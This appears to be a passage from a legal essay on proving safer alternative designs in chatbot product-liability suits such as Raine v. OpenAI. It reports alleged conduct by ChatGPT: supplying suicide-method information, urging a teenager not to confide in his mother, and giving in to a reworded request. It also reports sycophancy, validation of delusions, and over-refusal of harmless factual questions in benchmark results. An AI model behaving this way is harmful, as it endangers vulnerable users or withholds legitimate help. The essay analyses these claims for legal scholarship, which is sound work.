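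In *When the Tool Breaks*, Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) test this limit with their Architectural Defect Doctrine. Under it, vendors would be strictly liable for choosing a system that generates text probabilistically for high-stakes legal research, if a feasible alternative with zero fabrication exists. In April 2026, a defendant's appointed lawyer admitted to a federal appeals court that Thomson Reuters' research tool CoCounsel had fabricated quotations and misrepresented what cases had held. The court removed the lawyer and denied him his fee, while Thomson Reuters faced no proceeding.

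That alternative is hard to identify. Henderson and colleagues describe a "quotes-only" system that assembles its answers from existing passages, as Google does when it highlights part of a web page in reply to a search. Such a system wouldn't invent quotations, but it also couldn't draft an argument in its own words, which is much of what lawyers buy a generative tool to do. Thomson Reuters could therefore cite *Theriot* and argue that the proposal is really for a search engine.

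A narrower alternative avoids most of this objection. The vendor could let the model write freely, then check every citation and quotation against its own database of cases and remove any that don't match. Lawyers would keep the tool they paid for, and a claimant could measure the rate of invented quotations with and without the check. The check wouldn't catch the model misdescribing a real case's holding, so "zero fabrication" would be true only of the quotations and citations. It also wouldn't help much with a chatbot that encourages a despairing user, because no database contains the right reply.

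## The developer's earlier versions, written rules and later fixes

A developer can hardly call an alternative a different product if it once sold that alternative under the same name to the same customers. An earlier version of a chatbot also shows that the developer knew how to build it and could afford to run it, and that people found it useful enough to keep using. Without that version, a claimant would need an expert to argue these points. In California, the developer may have to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks, so a developer that dropped a safeguard has to explain why.

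The developer may have had a good reason for replacing an older model or dropping a safeguard. The older model may have been safer only because it could do less, or the safeguard may have blocked too many harmless questions. The claimant also has to show that the safeguard existed in the form she describes and would have worked in the newer system. *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is based largely on rules the developer discarded, shows how hard that can be.

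### The alternatives in the Raine complaint

Adam Raine, a Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at 16. His parents sued that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, advised him against confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note. It claims that the design was defective under both of California's tests and also claims negligence.

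The lawyers call the safer alternatives "both feasible and obvious." Their main alternative is a 2022 rule under which, they allege, ChatGPT refused to engage with suicide or self-harm at all. They also cite ChatGPT's refusals of requests for copyrighted text and argue that OpenAI could have made the system end dangerous conversations automatically. The negligence claim adds age verification, parental controls and more thorough testing before launch.

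The copyright refusals are good evidence for a modest alternative, because they show that OpenAI had a way to decline one request and continue the conversation. Edelson PC cites ChatGPT declining to supply the full text of a book about OpenAI and declining to make an image of a public figure for Adam. Neither example shows ChatGPT stopping the conversation, although the lawyers describe it that way. The message about the image ends by inviting Adam to ask for something else.

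Requests for a named book are also fairly easy to recognize, whereas a novelist, a nurse and someone in danger might all ask about suicide in identical words. According to the complaint, OpenAI told a June 2025 hearing in the copyright litigation that it trained its models to refuse requests for instructions on making poison. That is a closer comparison, because the model again has to judge a dangerous request without knowing who is asking. But GPT-4o already refused some of Adam's requests. In one exchange in the complaint, it resisted at first and then answered once he gave a different reason for asking. An expert would therefore need to propose a more reliable refusal and explain how OpenAI could have trained or enforced it.

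Ordinary software can end a conversation once it receives a trigger. OpenAI's safety classifier scored Adam's messages as he sent them, so it could have served as that trigger. But the lawyers cite no instance of ChatGPT ending a text conversation with any user, so their argument for this alternative relies on OpenAI having had the components rather than having sold the design. Whether a shutdown would have helped Adam is a separate and difficult question.

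### What the rules of 2022, 2024 and 2025 required

The refusal rule is the only one of these alternatives that the lawyers say OpenAI had and then removed. They trace its removal through three published documents.

| Date | What OpenAI's text required on self-harm | What the Raine complaint alleges |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts it | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
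| May 8, 2024 | Let users feel heard, offer crisis resources, do not quit the conversation, do not encourage or enable self-harm | OpenAI dropped the refusal rule |
| February 12, 2025 | Try to prevent imminent harm, never quit the conversation, do not encourage or enable self-harm | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content |

The 2022 text is narrower than the lawyers' description. They plead that the rule was a hard stop that prevented "any dialogue" that could normalize self-harm. The text deals with users who request "inappropriate content," and its entry for self-harm covers material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. A request for details of a method would probably fall under it. A user who writes that he wants to die has not requested such content, and the passage that Edelson PC reproduces does not require ChatGPT to turn him away.

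The rule was also addressed to people OpenAI had hired to write or rate sample answers, not to the audience they suggest. The sentence that introduces it first tells the reader that "you should still take on a task," and then explains what "the Assistant" should reply. The catalog entry for *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines* likewise describes the document as guidance used in fine-tuning, which is part of post-training. Fortune (2023) reported on the guidelines soon after they became public and took them to mean that ChatGPT was supposed to decline such requests. That account of the aim is fair, and it helps the Raines because it predates the lawsuit by more than two years.

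In May 2024, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with its Model Spec, five days before it launched GPT-4o. The new passage on mental health told the assistant to give users "a space" to feel heard, to encourage them to seek support, and not to "change or quit the conversation." The lawyers treat this as the end of the refusal rule, but elsewhere in the same complaint they plead that the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests" and that the trouble came from other instructions, such as one to assume that users had good intentions. If the second account is right, OpenAI kept much of its narrow 2022 rule and added an instruction to stay in the conversation.

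A claimant may do better to challenge that instruction. It is a specific sentence that OpenAI wrote, it bears directly on what allegedly went wrong, and the proposed alternative is simply to remove it or add an exception for a user who describes an attempt. The claimant would have to show that the sentence affected the model, but not that ChatGPT once refused all talk of suicide.

The February 2025 revision left self-harm out of its list of disallowed content and covered it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations. Edelson PC presents this as a removal. The only earlier list that the complaint reproduces is from 2022, so it is unclear what the February revision removed that the May 2024 document had not already dropped. The lawyers also quote a passage acknowledging that a model might cause harm by following instructions, but they omit its exception for certain categories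 that need "refusal or extra caution." The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains those words. By October 2025, OpenAI had changed "extra caution" to "safe completion," its term for answering as far as the model safely can. The omitted words don't refute the pleading, since extra caution is weaker than refusal, but a defense lawyer would read them to the jury.

The complaint gives two different dates for the end of the rule, May 2024 in its factual section and February 2025 in the paragraph that pleads the safer alternatives. If OpenAI dropped the rule in May 2024, Adam never used ChatGPT while it was in force, and it never applied to GPT-4o after launch. OpenAI could then argue that the earlier design suited older models but not GPT-4o. If the rule lasted until February 2025, comparing Adam's conversations before and after that date would be a rough test of its effect.

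The evidence for the February date is weak under that test. The lawyers allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. But they also allege that ChatGPT was already discussing methods with him by January, a month before the revision. His messages could have multiplied because the rule changed, because his condition was getting worse, or because he was getting into the habit of using ChatGPT, and we can't tell which from one user's history.

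### From a written rule to the model's behavior

Even a clear rule with a clear date would show only what OpenAI wanted. When OpenAI introduced the Model Spec in May 2024, it wrote that it intended to use the document to guide researchers and the people who rate answers during training, and that it would explore whether models could learn from the text directly. GPT-4o launched five days later, when most of its training must already have been over. Unless the trainers had been working from a draft, the May 2024 text can't have had much influence on the launch version, although the lawyers write that it "reprogrammed" ChatGPT.

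The same problem affects the later documents. OpenAI issued another version of the Model Spec on April 11, 2025, the day Adam died, and nobody outside the company can tell from the date which model, if any, it had already shaped. *SpecEval* (2025) measures how closely models follow their makers' published rules by comparing a model's answers with its own developer's specification. A claimant needs that kind of measurement for both the old model and the new one.

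Another family's lawsuit, *Carrier v. OpenAI*, contains some evidence of how the older model behaved. A mother is suing over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. According to Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, Alice asked ChatGPT in March 2024 how to deal with suicidal thoughts, and it suggested confiding in someone she trusted, calling a helpline, considering therapy and making a safety plan. When she wrote that she wanted to die, it urged her to seek help at once and told her that her life was valuable. Her mother's lawyers call these replies appropriate.

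Both replies date from the period when, according to the Raines' lawyers, ChatGPT refused any discussion of suicide, but it evidently didn't refuse Alice. This weakens the case for the broad version of the refusal rule. However, an earlier version that talks sensibly to a suicidal person is a more attractive alternative, because it avoids the objection that a flat refusal would abandon people who need help.

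The Carrier lawyers also date the decline differently. They allege that ChatGPT went on replying appropriately throughout 2024, although GPT-4o had been Alice's default model since May. In January 2025, when she said that she wanted to hurt herself, GPT-4o still encouraged her to seek human contact. They blame a series of updates from November 2024 onward that made the model more natural, more emotional and more agreeable. On this account, the safer design is an early snapshot of GPT-4o, and the May 2024 rule change did not visibly harm her conversations. OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it expects new cases of this kind to join the coordinated proceeding, and its lawyers could then compare the two accounts.

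Alice's messages also changed over those months. In early 2024 she asked short, direct questions. By the summer of 2025 she had confided in the chatbot for more than a year, and its memory held much of what she had told it. Either the later model snapshot or the longer history could explain the worse answers. To separate the two effects, an expert would have to give the later conversation to the old snapshot, if OpenAI still has it.

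For a few days in April 2025, the earlier design was unusually easy to identify. Anyone harmed by the sycophantic GPT-4o update before OpenAI withdrew it could propose the model that the company had been running the week before. Returning to that model cost close to nothing, and OpenAI itself preferred it once the update's faults were plain. In its longer account, the company wrote that its tests before release had looked good and that small trials suggested users liked the new model, but that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The withdrawal therefore proves that going back was feasible, while the testers' records would bear on whether OpenAI should have held the update back.

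The episode does little to support either family's case. Adam died 13 days before the update began. Alice died in early July, when the restored line of models had been running for two months, and the worst replies in her mother's complaint date from June and July. Tech Justice Law also illustrates the more sycophantic tone of late April with a reply from April 21, three days before the update's general release. Alice could have received the update early as part of a test, but only OpenAI's records would show that.

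In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, another suit over GPT-4o, the plaintiffs plead their alternatives more briefly. In its summary of the complaint, the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) lists true refusal or termination for self-harm content, robust crisis escalation, and effective guardrails deployed elsewhere. Refusing a request and terminating a conversation are different designs with different drawbacks, and "elsewhere" could mean another part of ChatGPT or another company's product. The list is probably detailed enough for a complaint, but at trial an expert would have to pick one design and say what it would have done in the conversation at issue.

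### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the Raine complaint on November 25, 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), it argued that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT," that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. Futurism, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI also attributed the harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, and pointed to its terms of service. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selected portions of his chats, and explains that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

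In these reports, OpenAI mainly disputes causation and does not argue that a safer design was impossible. Its best fact is the 100 referrals, because a jury might conclude that someone who ignored that many would also have ignored a refusal. But the family can use the referrals too, as evidence that the system repeatedly recognized the danger. The two sides seem to agree on what it did next, which Edelson PC describes as suggestions to reach out for help followed by more conversation. The family's alternative therefore differs from the product as sold mainly in what happens after a referral, a difference that is narrower and easier to test than the complaint's language suggests.

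The misuse defense is weaker. Under California law, makers are expected to design for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI had been publishing instructions for conversations with suicidal users in its Model Spec since May 2024. The Model Spec is much better evidence here than on feasibility because it proves that the company anticipated these conversations, though it can't prove how the model behaved.

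### Scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5

A developer's own tests can compare versions directly, which a written rule or a handful of transcripts can't do. The Raines' lawyers rely on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the technical report it published with that model in August 2025. By their account, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers gave it one prompt at a time, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. They conclude that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts and so missed what happens in the long conversations the product encouraged.

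OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that a language model grades each answer, and the score is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policy. A score of 73.5% therefore means that 26.5% of answers failed. Edelson PC's description of these figures as success rates for "identifying" self-harm instructions is not quite accurate. In the category of the same name, the addendum reports 80.5% for the default GPT-5 model of August 15 and 89.0% for the version that replaced it on October 3.

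The fall from 100% to 73.5% probably has more than one cause. OpenAI built the harder tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. GPT-4o therefore faced conversations that were more difficult as well as longer. To show that length was responsible, testers would need to give the model the same difficult requests with and without the preceding conversation. The lawyers have some separate evidence that length matters, because they quote OpenAI's acknowledgment in August 2025 that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions." But they call the company's emphasis on this problem a distraction from the rule change. They may regret that, because a refusal rule taught in training could have weakened in the same way over a long conversation, while an automatic stop outside the model would not have.

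The scores also differ between documents. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.1 lists higher scores for the same two versions of the default model, and includes one for GPT-5 Thinking, which works through a problem before it answers.

| Version | Score as first cited | Score in the GPT-5.1 system card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, several rounds | 73.5% (by the complaint's account) | Not given |
| GPT-5 default, August 15 | 80.5% | 85.8% |
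| GPT-5 default, October 3 | 89.0% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Not given | 97.9% |

The August version's score rose by more than five points between the two documents, although the model was supposedly the same. That is most of the seven-point gap between it and GPT-4o. To use these numbers in court, an expert would have to run every version on the same conversations with the same grader.

Suppose such a test confirmed the failure rates of 26.5% for GPT-4o and 11.0% for the October version. If the newer model fails only where the older one does, it would avert 58% of GPT-4o's failures on single answers, so it would more likely than not have prevented any given failure. Over ten independent answers of the same difficulty, GPT-4o would fail at least once in 95.4% of conversations and the October version in 68.8%. The newer model would then prevent all failures in only 28% of the conversations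 where GPT-4o failed. The category also covers only instructions, while much of the Raine complaint concerns encouragement and secrecy. A model could score perfectly on instructions and still tell a teenager not to talk to his mother.

Newer versions are not reliably safer, which can help a claimant. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant reports self-harm scores for four successive default models: 83.6% for GPT-5.1, 93.6% for GPT-5.2, 88.4% for GPT-5.3 and 87.8% for GPT-5.5. Somebody harmed by GPT-5.3 could propose GPT-5.2 as the alternative, since OpenAI had already sold it and its failure rate on this test was just over half that of GPT-5.3. OpenAI would answer that GPT-5.2 did worse on hateful and gory content, and an alternative has to be safer overall. It would also note that scores vary from run to run and that it tested the models without ChatGPT's other safeguards, so the scores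 don't measure the safety of the product people used.

### The October 2025 figures

OpenAI made its strongest claims about a safer version with the October 3 update. It reported in the addendum that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and had made responses that fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less common. Scores rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on a new test of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and from 27.3% to 92.6% on a new test involving signs of delusion, psychosis or mania.

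These gains are probably smaller than they look. OpenAI wrote the new tests around situations that the old model handled badly, then compared that model with an update meant to fix those situations. On the older category of self-harm instructions, failures fell by 44%, from 19.5% to 11.0%, which is still a substantial improvement and a more believable one.

According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, clinicians contributed guidance and reviewed more than 1,800 responses, and expert evaluations found that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. OpenAI chose the prompts for their high risk. The comparison has the advantage that clinicians judged the responses and that GPT-4o is the model in the lawsuits.

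The October work also combined several changes. OpenAI lists new training, wider access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take a break, and the rerouting of sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The model scores don't measure what the hotlines or reminders contributed. The rerouting may be the most useful change for a claimant, because it leaves GPT-4o as it was and sends only the dangerous conversations to another model. She could argue that in April 2025 OpenAI should have sent them to its safest model at the time. She needs that model's scores from April to make this argument, not the scores of a model OpenAI released in August.

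### When a jury may hear about a later fix

Relevant evidence of earlier designs is generally admissible. But if the developer makes a fix after the injury, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a claimant from using that fix to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The usual reason is that companies would hesitate to make their products safer if every improvement could be used as an admission of fault.

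The rule has exceptions. A judge may admit a later fix to contradict a witness or, if the defendant disputes the point, to prove that a precaution was feasible. A developer can therefore keep its October update from the jury by conceding that a safer design was feasible. The concession helps the claimant because she no longer has to prove feasibility, but she would still need other evidence that the alternative would have prevented the harm and was worth its drawbacks.

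A developer may try to avoid both outcomes by testifying that the change was possible but seemed unwise at the time. Courts disagree about whether such testimony disputes feasibility. In *Tuer v. McDonald* (1997), a patient died after doctors stopped his blood thinner before an operation, and the hospital then changed its practice. Maryland's highest court, applying a similar state rule, excluded evidence of the change because the doctors had testified that they weighed competing risks and had not said that continuing the drug was impossible. OpenAI could similarly describe its decision to keep suicidal users talking as a judgment about competing risks.

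California law is more favorable to claimants. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code excludes later fixes only as proof of negligence or culpable conduct. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured when a vehicle plunged into a canyon blamed its aluminum gearbox, which the maker had later switched to a stronger iron. The state's Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch because the claim was for strict liability. It reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a product dangerous just to keep evidence out of one case. The Raines plead both strict liability and negligence, so a judge might admit the October update on the strict liability claim and tell the jury to ignore it on the negligence claim, which jurors may find hard to do.

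Most federal courts apply Rule 407 even when the claim arises under state law. A family suing OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco could therefore be barred from using evidence of a later fix that a family in the nearby state court can use. Texas has a rule like the federal one, but claimants there must prove that the safer design was feasible. A developer that disputes feasibility may therefore make evidence of its own later fix admissible.

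Test results are easier to admit into evidence than the fix, because several federal appeals courts have held that Rule 407 does not cover investigations or analyses done after an injury. A claimant could therefore argue that GPT-4o's 73.5% result is admissible even if the judge removes GPT-5's figure from the same page.

Even if a court admits evidence of a later fix, that evidence doesn't prove the fix was available earlier. The legal question is what OpenAI could have done by April 11, 2025, and GPT-5 came out that August. The company may have needed training methods, computing power or clinical advice that it did not yet have. This objection is weaker for conventional software. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, within weeks of the Raines' suit, and other companies had offered such controls on phones and games for years. The objection is harder to judge for changes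 in training. In an undated post, OpenAI describes teaching ChatGPT to connect warning signs that emerge over a conversation, and in February 2026 it announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. A claimant would want internal documents showing when engineers first proposed this work, what it required and why it wasn't done sooner.

Rule 407 excludes only measures taken after the claimant's own injury. Because the product changes every few weeks, the rule may exclude a change in one claimant's case but not in a later claimant's. The April 2025 withdrawal came after Adam's death but before Alice's, and the October update came before any injury from November on. For claimants injured from November on, the new model is a design that OpenAI had already sold, and a company that kept an older model running beside it would have to explain why.

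## Comparison with competitors' models

If every version a developer sold was equally dangerous, a claimant can look instead at competitors' models. If a rival chatbot sold at the same time for the same purpose behaved more safely in the same situation, another company had already built a safer design, paid for it and found users for it.

### Rival products in ordinary cases

Under the American Law Institute's comments on section 2(b), a product already on the market can serve as the reasonable alternative if it does the same or a very similar job at lower risk and comparable cost. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a tire exploded and injured a mechanic who had mounted it on a rim of the wrong size, despite a warning label. He blamed the bead, the ring of steel wire that grips the rim, and proposed a stronger one wound from a single strand. The jury heard that Goodrich's competitors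 had adopted that bead by the early 1980s, and that Goodrich followed in 1991, a year after it made the tire. The Supreme Court of Texas upheld the finding of a design defect.

Martinez used the rival tires to support changing one part, the bead. His experts could explain why the single-strand bead was stronger, and nobody had to ask whether the competitors also used better rubber. A rival chatbot differs from the defendant's in nearly every layer, and a claimant can usually see only its answers. She may be able to prove that the rival chatbot was safer but not what the defendant should have changed.

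The competitor's model must also be the same kind of product as the defendant's. *Beyond Simulations* compares Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, with several GPT models on questions about suicide. In *Hosford*, the Alabama court considered a smoke alarm with a second sensor a different product from one with a single sensor. A court that took the same view would probably consider a therapy chatbot a different product from a general assistant, even if the therapy chatbot answered those questions much better.

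### The tests of 2025

A study by Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, covers models that were on sale before the deaths in the *Raine* and *Carrier* cases. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, the researchers put 30 questions about suicide, which experts had sorted by risk, to ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each model every question 100 times, for 9,000 answers in all, and counted how often it answered directly. HealthDay reports that none of the models directly answered a very-high-risk question, but that they did not meaningfully distinguish between intermediate risk levels. The odds of a direct answer were about twice as high for Claude as for ChatGPT (odds ratio 2.01), and less than a tenth as high for Gemini (0.09). If ChatGPT answered a question directly half the time,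 those ratios would mean that Claude did so 67% of the time and Gemini 8%.

A lawyer suing OpenAI might therefore propose Gemini as the safer design. But Gemini also declined to say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), and ChatGPT declined to name online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. The rate of direct answers is a poor measure of the failure rate, since some refusals were failures too. PsyPost adds that the study did not test longer conversations and that a model may have refused because of a keyword rather than the context.

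An earlier study suggests that Gemini's reluctance did not come from better judgment. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025), models rated possible replies to suicidal people, and their ratings were compared with those of experts. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports scores of 36.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45.7 for ChatGPT-4o and 54.5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, where a lower score is closer to the experts. Gemini's score was roughly that of untrained school staff.

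In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) compares Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that ran ChatGPT at the time. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests, o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 tended to agree with users who seemed delusional, especially in longer conversations.

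The best alternative to GPT-4o in those results may be OpenAI's own o3, though o3 also refused many fairly harmless requests. But OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, five days after Adam Raine died, and Anthropic released the Claude 4 models in May. o3 must already have existed when he died, which helps his parents prove that a safer design was feasible, but they couldn't say that anyone was selling it at the time.

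OpenAI warned that it was not aiming for exact comparisons. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, and OpenAI tested Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send messages to a model without the consumer app. One test replayed conversations that human testers had developed to break OpenAI's models. This favored Claude, because nobody had searched for its weaknesses in the same way. In one test of attempts to defeat the models' safeguards, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for the automated grader's mistakes.

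### Longer conversations with newer models

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant newer test, which used finished products. A language model played six people in crisis, including teenagers and an elderly widow, and talked to chatbots through their public interfaces in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The simulated user was thinking about suicide in half of the conversations and planning it in the other half. Another model, GPT-5.4, then flagged harmful behavior, such as validating harmful beliefs or displacing human contact.

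| Product, mid-2026 | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, three characters | 85.0% to 92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

These rates are per conversation, so the formula for averted failures applies directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have averted at least 57% of Grok 4.3's failures, whether or not the two tend to fail in the same conversations. Someone harmed by Grok could therefore argue that Gemini would more likely than not have avoided the failure, if the simulated users resembled her. For a GPT-5.5 user who proposed Claude Sonnet 5 as the alternative, the minimum is only 40%, and the two products differed by just eight failures in 120 conversations each, which could be chance.

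*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested many more models, but not finished apps. It ran 125 combinations of model, system prompt and reasoning setting in conversations of up to 20 turns with the same 200 simulated patients. Scores, which combined clinical judgment with asking about the danger, ranged from 52.39 to 96.11 out of 100. Almost every model showed sound judgment, but they varied widely in whether they asked the questions needed to understand the risk. Some cheap models scored nearly as high as much more expensive ones, which helps a claimant, who has to show that the safer design was affordable.

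Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score in K-Bench. In *DistressBench* (2026), which measures support in a crisis, it scored 0.694, well behind GPT-5.6 Terra at 0.764 and statistically tied with several models from Google and DeepSeek. Apparently because of a filter, it returned nothing in 10.5% of runs where the user had survived a suicide attempt, but in only 0.8% where the user was planning one.

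Sycophancy rankings are no more stable. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites two benchmarks that ranked the same models in opposite orders because one counted agreement with factual claims and the other counted ways of sparing a user's feelings. A party that chooses its benchmark after seeing the rankings can probably find a competing model that looks better or worse. Before looking at the scores, the expert should choose a test that measures the behavior that allegedly caused the harm.

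### What made the rival safer

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the failures came from system prompts, training, product design or something else. Grok and Claude, for example, differ in their training text, size, users and intended personality. With six products and dozens of differences between them, no statistical adjustment can isolate the effect of any one difference. The models' release dates also confound the comparison, which is why Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, advise against using their results to compare different companies' models.

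The three Character.AI characters, a best friend, a therapist and a bully, all ran on the same model. Their rates were within eight percentage points of one another, so the choice of character probably explains little of the much larger gap between Character.AI and Claude. K-Bench found that instructions to behave therapeutically mainly helped the weaker models, which suggests that a better system prompt would have closed part of the gap for some of them.

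A claimant might answer that she doesn't need to identify what makes the rival product safer, because her proposed alternative is the whole product. The Institute's comments partly support her. Against a company that trains its own models, though, her argument comes close to saying that it should have been a different company, with another firm's private data and methods. The argument is much stronger against an app maker that rents its model, because it could have rented the rival's. The proposed change is then the whole rival model, and nobody has to work out which part of it makes it safer.

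### The model tested and the product sold

Most researchers test models through an API, which leaves out the consumer app's system prompt, memory and often its classifiers. Klem and Peters measured the difference this makes by giving four companies' models the same Reddit accounts of personal conflicts through both the API and the app. The table combines their four measures of sycophancy.

| Model | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic in the consumer app |
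|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Claude was the least sycophantic of the four models when tested through the API but the third least sycophantic in the apps, while DeepSeek moved from fourth to second. An expert who relied on the API results would have recommended the wrong alternative for people who use the apps.

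The expert also can't correct API results with a standard adjustment, because the gap between API and web results varies by model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o in October 2025 in 14 conversations about conspiracies, delusions and fringe theories. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved worse in ChatGPT than through the API, though the difference was smaller. The gap can also change without notice. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested whether chatbots validate pseudo-science. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. By February 2026, its API score was still about 75, but 13 of 15 web answers scored zero.

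Replaying real conversations to a competitor's model seems to avoid the problem of artificial users, but a lower rate of harmful replies may not show that the competitor's model is safer, because the original model can also do better when rerun. Moore and colleagues took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm, and had newer and older models write the chatbot's next replies. About 86% of the original replies showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a false belief. The rate was 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 50.3% for a rerun of GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies.

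One study reran ChatGPT conversations that had been picked because the replies were bad. A new reply from the same model will usually be better than its worst, and the rerun also lacked ChatGPT's system prompt and memory. Every lawsuit likewise begins with a conversation that someone picked because the replies were bad. If an expert compares a rival model's fresh answers with that transcript, the rival will usually look safer even if it isn't. The expert has to rerun the defendant's model too and compare the two sets of fresh answers.

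### Who grades the answers

Clinicians, the obvious graders, are slow and disagree with one another. In Bentley, Belli and colleagues' *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians each graded 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, without knowing which model was which. They disagreed about a quarter of the time. In the most common kind of disagreement, one clinician called the chatbot's behavior best practice and another called it potentially very harmful. Opposing counsel would surely show the jury a conversation that divided the clinicians in this way.

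Automated graders agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, but they missed 15% to 23% of the behavior that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful. They may also be more accurate for one company's model than another's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 when it graded its own conversations and 0.71 when it graded Gemini's. Those figures are rough, with only 30 conversations per model, but a grader that makes more errors on one company's model can create an apparent difference between the models or hide a real one.

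K-Bench's grader matched its clinicians on 94.2% of items overall, but on only 77.5% of ratings of suicide risk severity. In the test by Liao and colleagues, six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behavior, but GPT-5.4 alone applied them to the conversations. If humans regraded the conversations, the largest gaps in the test's results would probably remain, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude might disappear.

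### A fair comparison

A fair comparison would use a competing model that was on sale on the date of the harmful conversation and did ordinary work about as well as the defendant's. A model that is safer only because it can't follow complicated requests would not have replaced the product for most users. The expert would test both finished apps with the claimant's memory and age settings. Simulated users would hold conversations as long as the real ones, since length changes behavior. Moore and colleagues found that adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

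Clinicians would then grade the answers without knowing which company's product produced them. Both products would also be asked harmless questions, including factual ones about suicide, and scored for usefulness. Without that score, a chatbot that refuses everything would rank first. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, for instance, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions.

No published test comes close to meeting all of these conditions. Liao and colleagues used the real apps but no human graders for the conversations, and Bentley and colleagues used blind clinicians but included no simulated users under 18. For older cases, it may be too late to run a better test. Nobody outside OpenAI can now test the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Moore and colleagues could still run a version of GPT-4o through the API, but without the rest of ChatGPT. A model may also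 change while keeping its name. In an August 2025 test of GPT-5, harmful behavior was about ten times as common as protective behavior, but when Kirgis and colleagues tested it through the same API in October, harmful behavior was much less common than protective behavior. Results that researchers recorded at the time, such as McBain's 9,000 answers, may therefore be more useful to a court than a better-designed test of the models available at the time of trial.

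Even a perfect comparison would prove only that a safer product existed. The claimant would still have to show which design choice made it safer, that the defendant could have made the same choice, and what this user would have done after a better answer.

### When every rival failed

If the comparison hurts the claimant's case, the developer may use it. Moore and colleagues report that every model they tested showed some of the harmful behaviors. A defense lawyer could cite this to argue that nobody knew how to prevent those behaviors.

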